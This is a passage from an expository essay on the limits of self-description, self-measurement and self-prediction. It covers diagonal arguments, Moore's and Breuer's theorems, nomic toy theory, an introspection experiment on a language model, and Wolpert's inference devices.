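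Higuchi shows that if the rows must include all functions, a complete table exists only when $B$ has a single member, in which case the entries distinguish nothing. But a complete table can exist if only certain functions are allowed. In one of Higuchi's examples, sets of whole numbers serve as programs, inputs and outputs. The set {14, 98} codes two instructions, "always output 4" and "output 7 once the input contains both 1 and 2". Given itself as input, it outputs only 4. The allowed functions are those that need only a finite part of the input to produce each output and never withdraw an output when more input arrives. Every such function has a set that represents it. Flipping is not allowed, because it would have to withdraw an output when new input arrived. A system can therefore represent all of its own operations if they can never withdraw an output.

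### Cantor, Tarski and Gödel

The oldest instance of the argument is Georg Cantor's theorem that a set always has more subsets than members. Suppose each member $a$ stands for a subset, and a table has 1 in row $a$ and column $x$ if $x$ belongs to that subset, and 0 otherwise. The flipped diagonal is the subset of members that do not belong to the subsets they stand for, and no member stands for it. An observer's possible records are finite strings, which one can list. By Cantor's theorem, one cannot list all the properties that such strings might have, so most of these properties are not named by any string.

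Logic needs an extra step, because a sentence of arithmetic is about numbers and not about sentences. Logicians therefore give every formula a code number. Let $\alpha$ be any property of numbers that the language can express. Let $\beta(v)$ be the formula "the sentence obtained by putting the number $v$ into formula number $v$ has a code with property $\alpha$". This formula has a code number too, say $e$. Put $e$ into $\beta$ and call the resulting sentence $G$. It concerns the sentence obtained by putting $e$ into formula number $e$, which is $G$ itself. Any theory $T$ that includes the standard axioms for whole numbers then proves

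$$G\leftrightarrow\alpha(\ulcorner G\urcorner),$$

where $\ulcorner G\urcorner$ is the code number of $G$. This is the diagonal lemma, and it works like a quine: the formula receives its own code. Yanofsky derives it by grouping formulas that $T$ proves equivalent. Higuchi works with the codes directly, because equivalent formulas have different code numbers, and a statement about those numbers can be true of one formula and false of the other.

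Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth follows from the lemma. Suppose the language had a formula $\mathrm{Tr}$ such that $T$ proved $\mathrm{Tr}(\ulcorner H\urcorner)\leftrightarrow H$ for every sentence $H$. With $\neg\mathrm{Tr}$ as the property $\alpha$, the lemma gives a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to $\neg\mathrm{Tr}(\ulcorner L\urcorner)$, and therefore to its own negation. So a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for its own language.

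Tarski's theorem bears on semantic capture because it shows that an account of truth for a language has to come from outside that language. Kurt Gödel wrote in a letter to Burks, which Svozil quotes, that a language cannot be completely described within itself because it cannot define the truth of its own sentences. But a richer language can define truth for it, and that richer language is also a set of symbols with rules, so the theorem does not show that the account has to come from something non-symbolic.

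To get Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, let $\alpha$ be "is not the code of a sentence that $T$ can prove". The lemma gives a sentence $G$ that is equivalent to its own unprovability. If $T$ proved $G$, that proof could be checked in $T$, so $T$ would also prove that $G$ is provable, which contradicts $G$. A consistent $T$ therefore does not prove $G$, so $G$ is true. If in addition $T$ never proves that a proof exists when there is none, it does not prove the negation of $G$ either. The lemma is also the starting point for Löb's theorem, which is about what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and for the paradox of the knower, which is about sentences describing what someone knows.

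### Programs that examine programs

In 1936 Alan Turing asked whether one program could determine, for every program and input, whether the program would eventually halt. Suppose $H$ does this, with $H(e,x)=1$ if program $e$ halts on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. Then we can write a program $p$ that, on input $n$, halts if $H(n,n)=0$ and loops forever if $H(n,n)=1$. Given its own number as input, $p$ halts exactly when $H(p,p)=0$, which is supposed to mean that $p$ does not halt. So $H$ cannot exist. A program that can *run* every other program does exist, and Higuchi points out that it causes no contradiction. The contradiction comes from requiring $H$ to give an answer even when program $e$ never halts on $x$.

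Rice's theorem extends this to every property that some computable functions have and others lack, such as giving 0 for every input. No program can determine, for every program, whether the function that program computes has the property. Yanofsky proves this from the recursion theorem. Some program $a$ computes a function with the property, and some program $b$ computes a function without it. If a decision program existed, one could write a program that obtains its own number, runs the decision program on it, and then behaves like $b$ if the answer is yes and like $a$ if it is no. Either answer would be wrong for this program. In this proof, a program's behaviour is impossible to decide because the program can access its own text. Properties of the text itself, such as whether it contains a semicolon, remain easy to check.

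These two theorems assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A deterministic machine with 10 bits and no input has 1,024 states. If it is still running after 1,024 steps, it has been in some state twice and will loop forever, so an outsider who counts the steps can tell whether it will ever halt. The machine could not do this within its own 10 bits, because the counter alone would fill them. For finite machines, the obstacle to self-prediction is again a lack of memory.

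The theorems also don't count against predictive capture. A deterministic program's text, present state and inputs already fix everything it will do, but there is no general method for working out what that is. Svozil draws the same distinction between deterministic and predictable systems.

| What the system describes | What is possible | What is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Its program text | A complete copy, as in a quine, and full use of that copy while running | A general method for discovering the text by observing behaviour |
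| Its momentary state | A summary, or an exact record if the system visits few enough states | A separate record, in a finite proper part, for every state of the whole |
| All its future behaviour | Following the program step by step, and proofs about particular programs | A general method for deciding whether programs halt, or any other non-trivial property of what they compute |

### From expressiveness to observation

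All the theorems in this family concern which functions a table can list, which properties a language can define, and which questions a program can decide. None of them involves an observer. A thermometer that reports "21" does not have to define truth or solve the halting problem, so Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think the reading is incomplete. According to Svozil, Gödel did not believe his incompleteness theorems were relevant to physics.

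Applying the diagonal argument to perception requires an additional premise about what perceiving involves. Svozil adds one explicitly for a system that inspects itself. Measurements label his table, and their outcomes are the entries. He replaces the flip with a disturbance, a function that changes every possible outcome into a different one, because he assumes that measuring a property always alters it. Some measurement is then missing from the table, just as 1, 0, 1 was missing from the answers of the three programs. But if even one outcome could survive the measurement unchanged, the disturbance would have a fixed point and the contradiction would disappear. Svozil grants that in classical physics one could in principle make the disturbance as small as one likes, for instance by giving the measuring part of the system a very small mass and the measured part a very large one. He bases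 the limit on quantum mechanics, where a measurement must exchange at least one whole quantum.

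## Can an observer measure its own complete state?

A quine has its own text because a programmer put it there, but an observer that measures itself has to find out its state through some interaction, which may change that state. In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore showed that measuring even a tiny deterministic machine can spoil the result in this way.

### Moore's automaton

Suppose an experimenter has a sealed machine and knows its design completely. It has two buttons, 0 and 1, and a lamp. Inside, it is always in one of four states, and each press moves it to another:

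| State | Lamp | After pressing 0 | After pressing 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | off | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | on | 2 | 2 |

The experimenter wants to know which state the machine was in when she received it. If the lamp was on, it was in state 4. If the lamp was off, it was in state 1, 2 or 3, and she could tell any two of these apart if she had already excluded the third. Pressing 0 separates state 1 from state 2, because the lamp comes on only if the machine started in state 1. Pressing 1 separates state 1 from state 3, because the lamp comes on only if it started in state 3. Either button separates state 2 from state 3.

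But when all three states are still possible, she has to start by pressing one of the buttons. Pressing 0 sends both state 1 and state 3 to state 4, and nothing she does afterwards can reveal which of the two the machine started in. Pressing 1 does the same to states 1 and 2. So if the machine started in state 1, no sequence of presses can establish that it did. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, likening the two buttons to measurements of an electron's position and velocity.

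The experimenter loses only information about the machine's earlier state. After pressing 1, she knows its present state, which is 4 if the lamp is on and 3 if it is off. She could also determine the earlier state if she had two copies of the machine in the same unknown state, by pressing 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The first lamp would be on and the second off for state 1, both would be off for state 2, and both would be on for state 3.

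Moore's experimenter is separate from the machine she tests, so self-reference does not cause her difficulty. An observer that tests itself would be in the same position as an experimenter who has only one copy of the machine.

### Breuer's theorem

The physicist and philosopher Thomas Breuer proved in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995) that an observer who is part of a system cannot distinguish all of that system's present states.

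The proof is easiest to follow in a small world whose complete state is three bits, with the first two bits being the observer. The world has eight possible states and the observer has four.

A restriction map $R$ takes a state of the world and returns the observer's state within it. Here it deletes the third bit, so $R(101)=10$. The observer is *properly included* in the world, which means that at least two different world states, such as 100 and 101, have the same restriction.

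The second ingredient is an inference map $I$. After a measurement, the observer is in some state $a$, and $I(a)$ is the set of total states he can infer from $a$ using everything he knows about how the measurement works. He has identified a total state $w$ if and only if $I(a)=\{w\}$.

The two maps have to be consistent, meaning that every total state in $I(a)$ must have $a$ as its restriction. For example, an observer in state 10 cannot correctly infer that the world is in state 011, because in that world he would be in state 01. The same consistency condition appears in *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010).

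Now suppose that the observer could identify both 100 and 101 whenever they occurred. Then there would be observer states $a$ and $a'$ with

$$I(a)=\{100\},\qquad I(a')=\{101\}.$$

By consistency, $a=R(100)=10$ and $a'=R(101)=10$, so $I(10)$ would have to be both $\{100\}$ and $\{101\}$, which is impossible. From being in state 10, he can infer at most that the world is in state 100 or 101. The same argument works for any two total states with the same restriction.

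For a finite world, this is close to the counting argument about the robot and its seven-bit log. Breuer's version also covers infinite observers, for which counting is no obstacle. If the world is an endless row of bits and the observer is the even-numbered ones, the observer has as many possible states as the whole row, so some code would give each row its own observer state. But the consistency condition does not let the observer choose a code. Its record is the state it is actually in, so if every row is possible, two rows that differ only in bit 1 give it the same record.

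The proof does not depend on how states change over time, so it holds whether the laws are deterministic or random. Breuer emphasizes that it holds for both classical and quantum systems.

### What an inside observer can still find out

The word "all" in the theorem matters because an observer can still identify some states of a world that contains him. Suppose the two-bit observer knows that he starts in state 00, and that an interaction will flip his second bit if the third bit of the world is 1. If the world starts in 000, it stays there, and if it starts in 001, it moves to 011. Afterwards the observer is in state 00 or 01, and from either he can work out the present state of the whole world, including himself.

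This does not contradict the theorem, because his inference works only for the two total states that the interaction can produce. If the world were in state 001 now, he would be in state 00 and would wrongly infer 000. He could rule out such cases because he knew his starting state. So an inside observer may be able to identify the present state of the whole on a particular occasion, but he has no method that works for every state the whole could be in.

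An outside observer does not face this limit. With three spare bits of her own, she could copy all three bits of the little world. She would then be inside a larger world that includes her bits, and the theorem would apply to her there. Distance alone does not put an observer outside a system. *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism* points out that an observer who is changed appreciably by interacting with a system counts formally as part of a larger system that he is measuring. No observer is outside the whole universe, so none can distinguish all of its present states.

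In quantum mechanics the theorem has a corollary about entanglement, in which two systems have a joint state that is not just a state of the one plus a state of the other. Consider two joint states of a pair of particles:

$$\frac{|01\rangle-|10\rangle}{\sqrt2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{|01\rangle+|10\rangle}{\sqrt2}.$$

In both states, measuring the two particles along a certain axis always gives opposite results. Along a suitable second axis, the first state still gives opposite results, but the second gives equal ones. Any measurement on the first particle alone, however, has the same statistics in both states. If the first particle is the observer's memory, he cannot tell which joint state he is in, but an outsider can by measuring both particles in many such pairs. According to Breuer, an observer therefore cannot measure this kind of correlation between himself and an outside system.

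The corollary depends on how one defines the observer's own state when he is entangled with something else. Breuer used the partial trace, a standard operation that keeps the statistics of one part of a system and drops its correlations with the rest. *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription* notes that his general results do not single out the partial trace and that he adopted it as a working assumption. Hansen and Wolf question an earlier step, in which the theorist assigns the observer a symbol and then asks whether the observer can measure it.

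Breuer's theorem, like the counting argument, is evidence against physical capture. But the theorem doesn't prevent a robot's log from determining its own contents, because the consistency condition guarantees that the log does.

Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, uses a diagonal argument to reach the stronger conclusion that no observer can perfectly observe even his own state. A perfect observer of a yes-or-no property must answer "yes" whenever the property holds, and must also be able to swap "yes" and "no" to test for its absence. This swap provides the reversal that a diagonal argument needs. Aerts defends the requirement by arguing that we learn nothing from a "yes" we would have received anyway. The requirement is reasonable for a laboratory instrument, whose output an engineer can rewire, but less obviously so for an observer testing himself, because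 switching the answers changes the state he is testing.

### Can a system discover its own abilities?

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, argue that no physical system can find out even what it is able to observe, which is less than its complete state. They define a representation as "a description encoded as classical data", which would include the robot's "21".

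In their model, a boundary separates a finite system $S$ from its environment. The two sides interact weakly enough for each to have its own internal state, and everything that passes between them fits into a fixed number of bits on the boundary. Each side alternately writes and reads these bits.

The bits mean nothing until the system compares them with a standard, just as measuring a length in metres requires something like a metre stick. Such a standard is called a *quantum reference frame* because any physical object used as a standard is ultimately a quantum system. In the greenhouse robot, it would be the machinery that turns the sensor's signal into whole degrees. The boundary bits that a frame reads are its *sector*. The frame's size is the number of two-valued parts needed to build it.

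The theorem has four clauses:

1. $S$ cannot use a frame $Q$ to determine $Q$'s own size, the size of its sector, or its complete input-output function.
2. $S$ cannot use $Q$ to determine these things for any other frame that $S$ contains.
3. $S$ cannot use $Q$ to determine the size or the input-output function of any frame in another system.
4. If $S$ consists of two separate parts, neither part can use its frames to determine the size or the input-output function of the other's frames.

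Three corollaries follow. First, one part of a system cannot specifically replace one of another part's frames with a chosen alternative. Second, one part cannot detect which changes of context cause another part to switch frames, although it may notice from the other part's behaviour that it is switching. Third, every system's model of the world is incomplete, because the system can receive inputs that it cannot predict. Adding frames or layers of self-monitoring will not complete the model.

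The proof of the first clause relies on counting. Suppose a frame reads 7 bits of the boundary. To combine and compare them, it needs more than 7 two-valued parts, say 100. Fields and colleagues argue that the frame therefore reads too few bits to count its own parts. Without that count, it cannot determine its architecture, and therefore cannot determine its sector or function.

This step needs more support. Seven bits are too few to record the separate states of 100 parts, but they are enough to write the number 100, which is 1100100 in binary. A program can also print its own length, just as a quine prints its own text. Fields and colleagues could answer that in such a case a designer supplied the number and the frame did not discover it by measurement. But then the obstacle is that the frame has no way to inspect the parts, and a shortage of bits alone does not show that it lacks one.

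Fields and colleagues have better support in another of Moore's theorems, which they use for the classical case. It states that no finite series of tests can determine the function of a black box, a machine that can be studied only through its inputs and outputs. A box that has output 0 for a thousand button presses may be built to output 1 for the next. If a system can study its own frames only through their inputs and outputs, it is a black box to itself, and the same limit applies. They add that, by Rice's theorem, even having a frame's program would not in general reveal its behaviour.

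They apply the theorem to artificial neural networks. During training, a network receives examples from its task and corrections from a supervisor, which change the strengths of its connections. Each unit has access only to the signals that reach it, not to the full architecture, the full set of connections or the function that the network computes. Adding a component to explain the network's behaviour would not provide this access, because that component would also have only its own inputs.

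Fields and colleagues also infer that a network cannot represent to itself whether it is in training. That may be true of the simple network in their example, but it is not true of every network. A language model can receive a sentence stating that it is in training, and it can use that sentence like any other input. This is compatible with their conclusion, since they allow that a system can learn about itself under supervision from its environment.

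### Is self-knowledge confabulation?

Fields and colleagues conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", in humans and everything else. To confabulate is to give a sincere explanation that one has made up without realising it. For instance, a patient who cannot remember the morning may describe a walk that never took place.

This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. Fields and colleagues grant that systems can model themselves and use these models to influence their own behaviour. They call the models heuristic because a system can neither build them by induction from its own observations nor test them completely. A heuristic model can still be accurate about many things. If a robot reports that its battery is at 20 per cent, the report leaves out almost everything about the robot, but it may be correct, and the battery may have caused it. The four clauses don't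 exclude this, because they concern the size and complete function of a frame, and a battery reading requires neither.

The argument would also prove too much. Fields and colleagues stress that models of oneself are subject to the same restrictions as models of the environment. If those restrictions made self-knowledge confabulation, they would do the same to a weather forecast or a map of the coast, yet we do not consider a map made up because it leaves out small details.

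How much of people's self-knowledge is confabulation is therefore an empirical question. Fields and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found that people who explained their own behaviour tended to rely on shared theories about what causes such behaviour, not on the actual causes. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned the pair's position.

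The shoppers knew which pair they had chosen but were wrong about why. The finding is therefore evidence against people's access to the causes of their behaviour, but much weaker evidence against their access to what they are feeling or seeing. It also shows why accuracy alone is poor evidence of self-knowledge. Someone who says "I'm irritable because I slept badly" may be right only because the common theory about sleep happens to fit. To show that a report draws on the person's own state, an experimenter has to change that state in a way that common theories would not predict and see whether the report changes too.

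Experimenters can do this more directly with language models, because they can alter a model's internal activity. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, did so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He first found the pattern of activity that corresponds to a concept, for example by comparing the model's activity on the same text in capital letters and in ordinary type. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about, questions it could not answer from the words of the conversation.

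With the best choice of layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, it almost never reported an injected thought. A model making up plausible answers would not be expected to name the right concept so often, so some of Claude's reports depended on its internal state. But it missed the injection in most trials, so such reports are too unreliable for monitoring a model.

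The injection experiment is compatible with the theorem of Fields and colleagues, which rules out complete access but allows partial and unreliable access. A success rate of 2 per cent or 90 per cent would also have been compatible, because the theorem does not predict how accurate a particular system's reports will be. The experiment tests accessible capture, in which the observer itself can obtain the string, and the limits on this seem to depend on how the system is built.

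### Limits on learning in a deterministic world

The kinds of interaction a physical theory allows can also limit what observers learn. Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2025), in *Epistemic horizons from deterministic laws*, study this in a model they call nomic toy theory, where "nomic" refers to its law-like interactions. Its objects are classical particles that have a definite position $q$ and momentum $p$ at all times, and its laws are deterministic.

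The observer, or *toy subject*, also consists of particles. Its knowledge depends only on its *manifest variable*, which we can picture as the position of a pointer on a scale. The observer has no direct access to the pointer's momentum. Before a measurement, the pointer is in a ready state, with a known position such as 0.

Measuring a particle's position changes the four quantities as follows:

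$$q_{\text{object}}\to q_{\text{object}},\qquad p_{\text{object}}\to p_{\text{object}}-p_{\text{pointer}},$$

$$q_{\text{pointer}}\to q_{\text{pointer}}+q_{\text{object}},\qquad p_{\text{pointer}}\to p_{\text{pointer}}.$$

If the pointer starts at 0, it ends at the object's position, so the subject learns that position exactly. But the interaction also shifts the object's momentum by the pointer's momentum, which the subject doesn't know.

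The subject could try to learn both quantities by using two pointers. Suppose the object has position 3 and momentum 8, and the pointers have momenta 2 and 4. The first pointer measures the object's momentum as 8, but the interaction shifts the object's position from 3 to 5. The second pointer then measures the position as 5, but this interaction shifts the object's momentum from 8 to 4. The two readings give the object's exact state between the measurements, but the subject doesn't completely know the object's initial state (position 3, momentum 8) or its final state (position 5, momentum 4).

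The subject cannot correct for the disturbance by measuring the first pointer's momentum beforehand, because that measurement needs a third pointer, which also disturbs the first. Suppose the third pointer has momentum 6. It correctly reads the first pointer's momentum as 2, but it also pushes the first pointer from 0 to 6. When the first pointer then measures the object's momentum of 8, it reads 14, and the subject cannot correct this reading without knowing the third pointer's momentum. Measuring that with a fourth pointer would create the same problem. Fankhauser and colleagues describe this as an infinite regress that never gives the subject reliable knowledge.

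Their main theorem is that a subject can learn a set of linear quantities together if and only if the *Poisson bracket* of every pair is 0. The bracket is a number that classical mechanics assigns to a pair of such quantities. For a single particle with position $q$ and momentum $p$, the bracket of $aq+bp$ and $cq+dp$ is $ad-bc$, so the bracket of position and momentum is 1 and the bracket of any quantity with itself is 0. For several particles, the bracket is the sum of each particle's contribution.

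The proof that no other sets can be learned takes a few lines. The allowed interactions preserve brackets, and the positions of different pointers always have bracket 0 with one another. Consider the final readings that do not depend on the pointers' unknown momenta. Each has the form

$$\text{reading}_i = Z_i + (\text{a combination of initial pointer positions}),$$

where $Z_i$ is a quantity of the object. The bracket of two readings is 0. The initial pointer positions contribute nothing to it, so the bracket of $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ must be 0 as well.

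For one particle, a subject can learn only one of position, momentum or some mixture of the two. For two particles, it can learn both the difference of their positions and the sum of their momenta, because the two contributions to the bracket, 1 and −1, cancel. In general, it can learn at most half of the independent quantities. The physicist Robert Spekkens had earlier built a toy theory that reproduces many quantum phenomena by postulating this limit on knowledge. In nomic toy theory, the limit follows from the interactions and from what the subject can read of itself.

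Fankhauser and colleagues remarked that a subject with direct access to its whole state would escape the limit. Their sequel, *The View from Within* (Gonda, Fankhauser and De les Coves, 2026), examines this more closely. It varies how much the subject can read of its own final state, how much it knows about the starting state of its instruments, and what it is trying to learn. The subject may want to learn the object's past state, its future state, or a property that the measurement leaves unchanged, so that an immediate repetition gives the same result. The paper calls measurements of this last kind *repeatable*.

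For past states and repeatable measurements, the subject can learn the following, where "half" means any set of quantities whose brackets are all 0:

| Known starting state of the instruments | Reads half its own variables: past | Reads half its own variables: repeatable | Reads its whole state: past | Reads its whole state: repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Half | Nothing | Everything | Nothing |
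| Half | Half | Half | Everything | Half |
| Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything | Everything |

A subject that reads its whole state can always learn the object's past state, because it can swap states with the object. After the swap, the subject has the object's old position and momentum and can read them. But the object now has the instrument's old state, so repeating the measurement would give an unrelated result.

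Gonda and colleagues regard the entry for repeatable measurements in the middle row as their most important result, because it shows that complete access to one's own state does not always remove the limit. In the two-pointer example, suppose the subject can read the pointers' momenta, 2 and 4, as well as their positions, 8 and 5. It can then subtract 2 from 5 to get the object's original position, 3, and subtract 4 from 8 to get its final momentum, 4. It now knows the object's complete state both before and after the measurement, but it cannot learn all this without changing that state.

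In the bottom row, the subject can record both the position and momentum of another particle, which seems to conflict with the idea that a subject with access to only half of its own variables must have limited knowledge. It can do this because it is made of two particles and so has two pointer positions, enough to record both values. Those two numbers cannot specify the subject's own four variables, so its record still does not capture its own complete state.

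These results hold for a narrow class of interactions, in which every quantity changes linearly, and Gonda and colleagues do not extend them to classical mechanics as a whole. Within that class, what a subject can measure depends almost entirely on what it already knows about its instruments. The 2025 paper had assumed that a subject could select a definite starting position by consulting its own manifest variable, and the sequel calls this assumption problematic. No interaction in the theory can make an instrument's starting state more definite. A subject whose instruments all start in completely unknown states can therefore never make a repeatable measurement that tells it anything.

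## Can an observer predict its own next observation?

When an observer forecasts something about itself, the forecast is a new event inside the observer and may change what happens next, whereas an astronomer's forecast of an eclipse has no effect on the moon. For example, if the greenhouse robot forecasts that its thermometer will reach 30 within the hour, it may open the vent as a result. The temperature may then stay below 30, and the forecast will be wrong because the robot acted on it. Self-description need not have this problem, since a quine's text is the same after the program has printed it.

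### Popper and MacKay

Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no predictor inside the world could predict everything about its own future, even if the world obeyed classical physics. Suppose a calculating machine has to predict its state at noon from a full description of its present state. Feeding the description into the machine changes its state, so the description is out of date as soon as the machine has it. The machine could allow for this change, but doing so would change its state again, and so on.

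The regress is about the physical effect of holding a description, so it doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem, which is about the sentences a theory can prove. According to Takács, however, Popper derived the impossibility of self-prediction from Gödel's work.

The brain researcher Donald MacKay applied the point to people. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagines a scientist who can see everything that happens in a person's brain, writes it down and shows the description to the person. If the description covers only the part of the brain that controls metabolism, the person can believe it without changing that part. If it covers the rate of breathing, the excitement of reading may alter that rate, but the scientist can calculate this effect and write a description that will be correct once the person has read it.

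MacKay thinks a scientist describing a person's brain to that person cannot allow for how reading the description changes the part of the brain that takes it in. To do so, the scientist would have to describe the brain as already in the state that reading the description will produce. The person would therefore make the description false by believing it, although the scientist can correctly believe it as long as he keeps it to himself. MacKay concludes that the description does not count as true, because a true description would have to be correct for everyone who believed it.

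This conclusion is too strong. If a note on the outside of a front door reads "Nobody who lives here has read this note", the neighbours can read it and correctly believe it. A resident who reads it makes it false, but can still correctly believe that it was true until then. Similarly, MacKay's person can accept that the description was true of their brain before they read it, though they can't accept it unconditionally as a description of their brain now.

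MacKay also doesn't prove that no description could be correct *after* the person reads it. A description $D$ would be correct then if a brain that has just read $D$ is in the state $D$ describes. His own breathing example shows that such descriptions sometimes exist, and he gives no general reason why there could not be one for the receiving part of the brain.

In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, MacKay makes a similar argument about someone choosing between porridge and prunes for breakfast. If the brain is deterministic, an observer who kept quiet might be able to predict the choice. But if the observer tells the chooser the prediction, to the chooser it is only an invitation to decide again. MacKay therefore defines voluntary actions as those that nobody could predict *to* the person, whether or not the brain is deterministic.

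But people who can defy a prediction don't always do so. If someone loves porridge and doesn't care what scientists say about breakfast, the prediction that they will eat porridge will still be correct after they hear it.

### Forecasts that allow for their own effect

The social scientist Herbert Simon and, separately, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani pointed out in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as long as the forecaster finds one that comes true given that reaction.

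Suppose the robot announces a chance $p$ that its thermometer will reach 30 within the hour, and opens the vent in proportion to $p$. With the vent shut, the true chance is 0.9. With the vent fully open, it is 0.4. In between, it is

$$f(p)=0.9-0.5p.$$

If the robot announces 0.9, the vent opens most of the way and the true chance falls to 0.45. If it announces 0.45, the true chance is 0.675. But if it announces 0.6, the true chance is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the forecast is correct. The number 0.6 is a fixed point of $f$, the solution to $p=0.9-0.5p$.

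MacKay said that an observer who tried to allow for the effects of his own prediction would be "doomed to an endless regress". For the robot, this regress converges. If it starts with a forecast of 0.9 and repeatedly allows for the effect of its last forecast, it gets 0.45, 0.675, 0.5625, 0.61875 and so on. Each step halves the distance to 0.6, so the forecasts converge on that value, just as Royce's maps within maps converge on a point.

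The regress does not always converge. If the true chance were $1-p$, a robot that started from 0.9 would alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 forever, although it could find the correct forecast, 0.5, by solving $p = 1-p$.

If the true chance changes continuously with the chance the robot announces, a correct forecast always exists. The true chance is at least 0 when the robot announces 0 and at most 1 when it announces 1, so the two must be equal for some announcement from 0 to 1.

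This guarantee disappears if the reaction can jump. Suppose the vent can only be open or shut, and the temperature always stays below 30 if it is open and always reaches 30 if it is shut. The robot opens the vent if it forecasts "30 or more" and leaves it shut otherwise. Both possible forecasts are then wrong, because the robot's reaction swaps yes and no, as in the diagonal argument, and such a swap has no fixed point. A robot whose job is to prevent overheating should make its forecasts of overheating false.

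Randomising restores the fixed point. The robot's forecast is correct if it announces a 0.5 chance of opening the vent and then tosses a fair coin to decide. Reflective oracles, which help formal agents reason about one another, also rely on randomisation. But a forecast of 0.5 is of little use for predicting whether the robot will open the vent.

### Ismael's box

The philosopher Jenann Ismael asks how such reactions can be compatible with determinism. In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could predict the whole future of a deterministic universe because it knew the laws of nature and the position and momentum of every particle. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, puts this intelligence inside the universe and has it predict which of a box's two lights will flash. The box receives the prediction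 and flashes red if it is "green" and green if it is "red".

Determinism does not rule out the box, which could be a simple deterministic program. But the intelligence seems bound to be right, because the past and the laws fix which light will flash, and also bound to be wrong. Extra time and computing power would not help, because its prediction, however early, is still a cause of what the box does.

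Ismael argues that no system inside the universe could have the information Laplace imagined. Given any collection of past events, however large, Newton's laws allow any later event either to happen or not, because bodies outside the collection might exert forces that change the outcome. The collection determines the later event only if we add that it contains everything there is, and an observer inside the universe can't learn that no matter how many facts it gathers.

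Special relativity adds another obstacle. Nothing travels faster than light, so some of the influences on an event even a fraction of a second from now cannot yet have reached the observer. *Laplace Meets Gödel* (Ismael, 2024) goes further and argues that no physical theory would allow Laplace's intelligence to exist in the world.

This explains why nobody inside the universe can be certain of predicting all of it. But even a predictor with all the relevant information could not type a correct prediction into the box. Suppose an engineer has the wiring diagram and knows that nothing will disturb the box. If she types "green", it will flash red, and if she types "red", it will flash green. She can still write "I will type green and the box will flash red" on a piece of paper and be right. If the box also took what she wrote on the paper as input, she would have to keep her prediction somewhere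 else.

An observer that predicts its own next observation may have nowhere outside itself to store the prediction. If the robot's vent controller reads every part of the robot's memory that could hold a forecast, the robot can't keep a forecast where the controller won't read it, whereas the engineer can write one on paper.

Takács goes further and concludes from the paradox that scientific determinism contradicts itself. But the contradiction arises only if we assume a predictor that must both tell the box its prediction and be right. A deterministic world can contain the box, the predictor and a wrong prediction. Ismael's *The Paradox of Predictability* (2016) discusses people who adopt the box's policy, and most of us would say that nothing could stop us from carrying it out.

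### Wolpert's inference devices

In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), the physicist David Wolpert derives limits from a definition that covers prediction, observation and memory, rather than from a regress. He criticizes an earlier argument that a prediction cannot account for the effect of a person learning it, replying that engineers already have methods for handling such feedback.

Let $U$ be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is a pair of functions on $U$. The setup function $X$ gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function $Y$ gives its answer, 1 for "yes" or −1 for "no". Each answer must occur in at least one history.

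Now let $\Gamma$ be some quantity that takes at least two values, such as whether the greenhouse is cold, mild or hot at noon. The device *infers* $\Gamma$ if for every possible value $\gamma$ there is a setup $x$ such that, in every history $u$ with that setup,

$$Y(u)=1\quad\text{if and only if}\quad \Gamma(u)=\gamma.$$

For example, the robot infers whether the noon temperature is cold, mild or hot if each of the questions "Is it cold?", "Is it mild?" and "Is it hot?" has its own setup, and the robot answers that question correctly in every history where it has that setup. The definition doesn't mention time, so the robot may answer before or after noon.

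Wolpert proves that no inference device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup in which it correctly answers "Is your answer no?", but its answer would then have to be "yes" exactly when it was "no". The result holds for a device of any computing power, and Wolpert concludes that in this limited sense Laplace was wrong. A device that could also give no answer would avoid a false one but leave the question open. Another device may be able to answer it, because Wolpert also proves that for every quantity, some possible device infers it.

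Wolpert proves a similar limit for pairs of devices. He calls two devices *distinguishable* if every setup of the first can occur together with every setup of the second. At most one of two distinguishable devices can infer the other's conclusion.

For the proof, suppose that they could. Then device 1 has a setup $x_1$ for the question "Is the other's answer yes?", which guarantees $Y_1=Y_2$. Device 2 has a setup $x_2$ for the question "Is the other's answer no?", which guarantees $Y_2=-Y_1$. Because the devices are distinguishable, some history contains both setups. In that history

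$$Y_1=Y_2=-Y_1,$$

which is impossible, since $Y_1$ is either 1 or −1. Whatever the two devices answer, one of them is wrong:

| Device 1: "Is the other's answer yes?" | Device 2: "Is the other's answer no?" | Which is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Device 2 |
| Yes | No | Device 1 |
| No | Yes | Device 1 |
| No | No | Device 2 |

The condition on setups is essential, because without it two devices can infer each other. Suppose the devices cannot be set up independently and always receive the same question. If each has to say whether the other's answer is yes, both can be right by giving the same answer, and if each has to say whether the other's answer is no, both can be right by giving opposite answers.

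One device can also infer another that cannot infer it. Wolpert describes three devices that infer one another in a circle, although any two are distinguishable. This is possible only because the setups of two of the devices can restrict the setup of the third.

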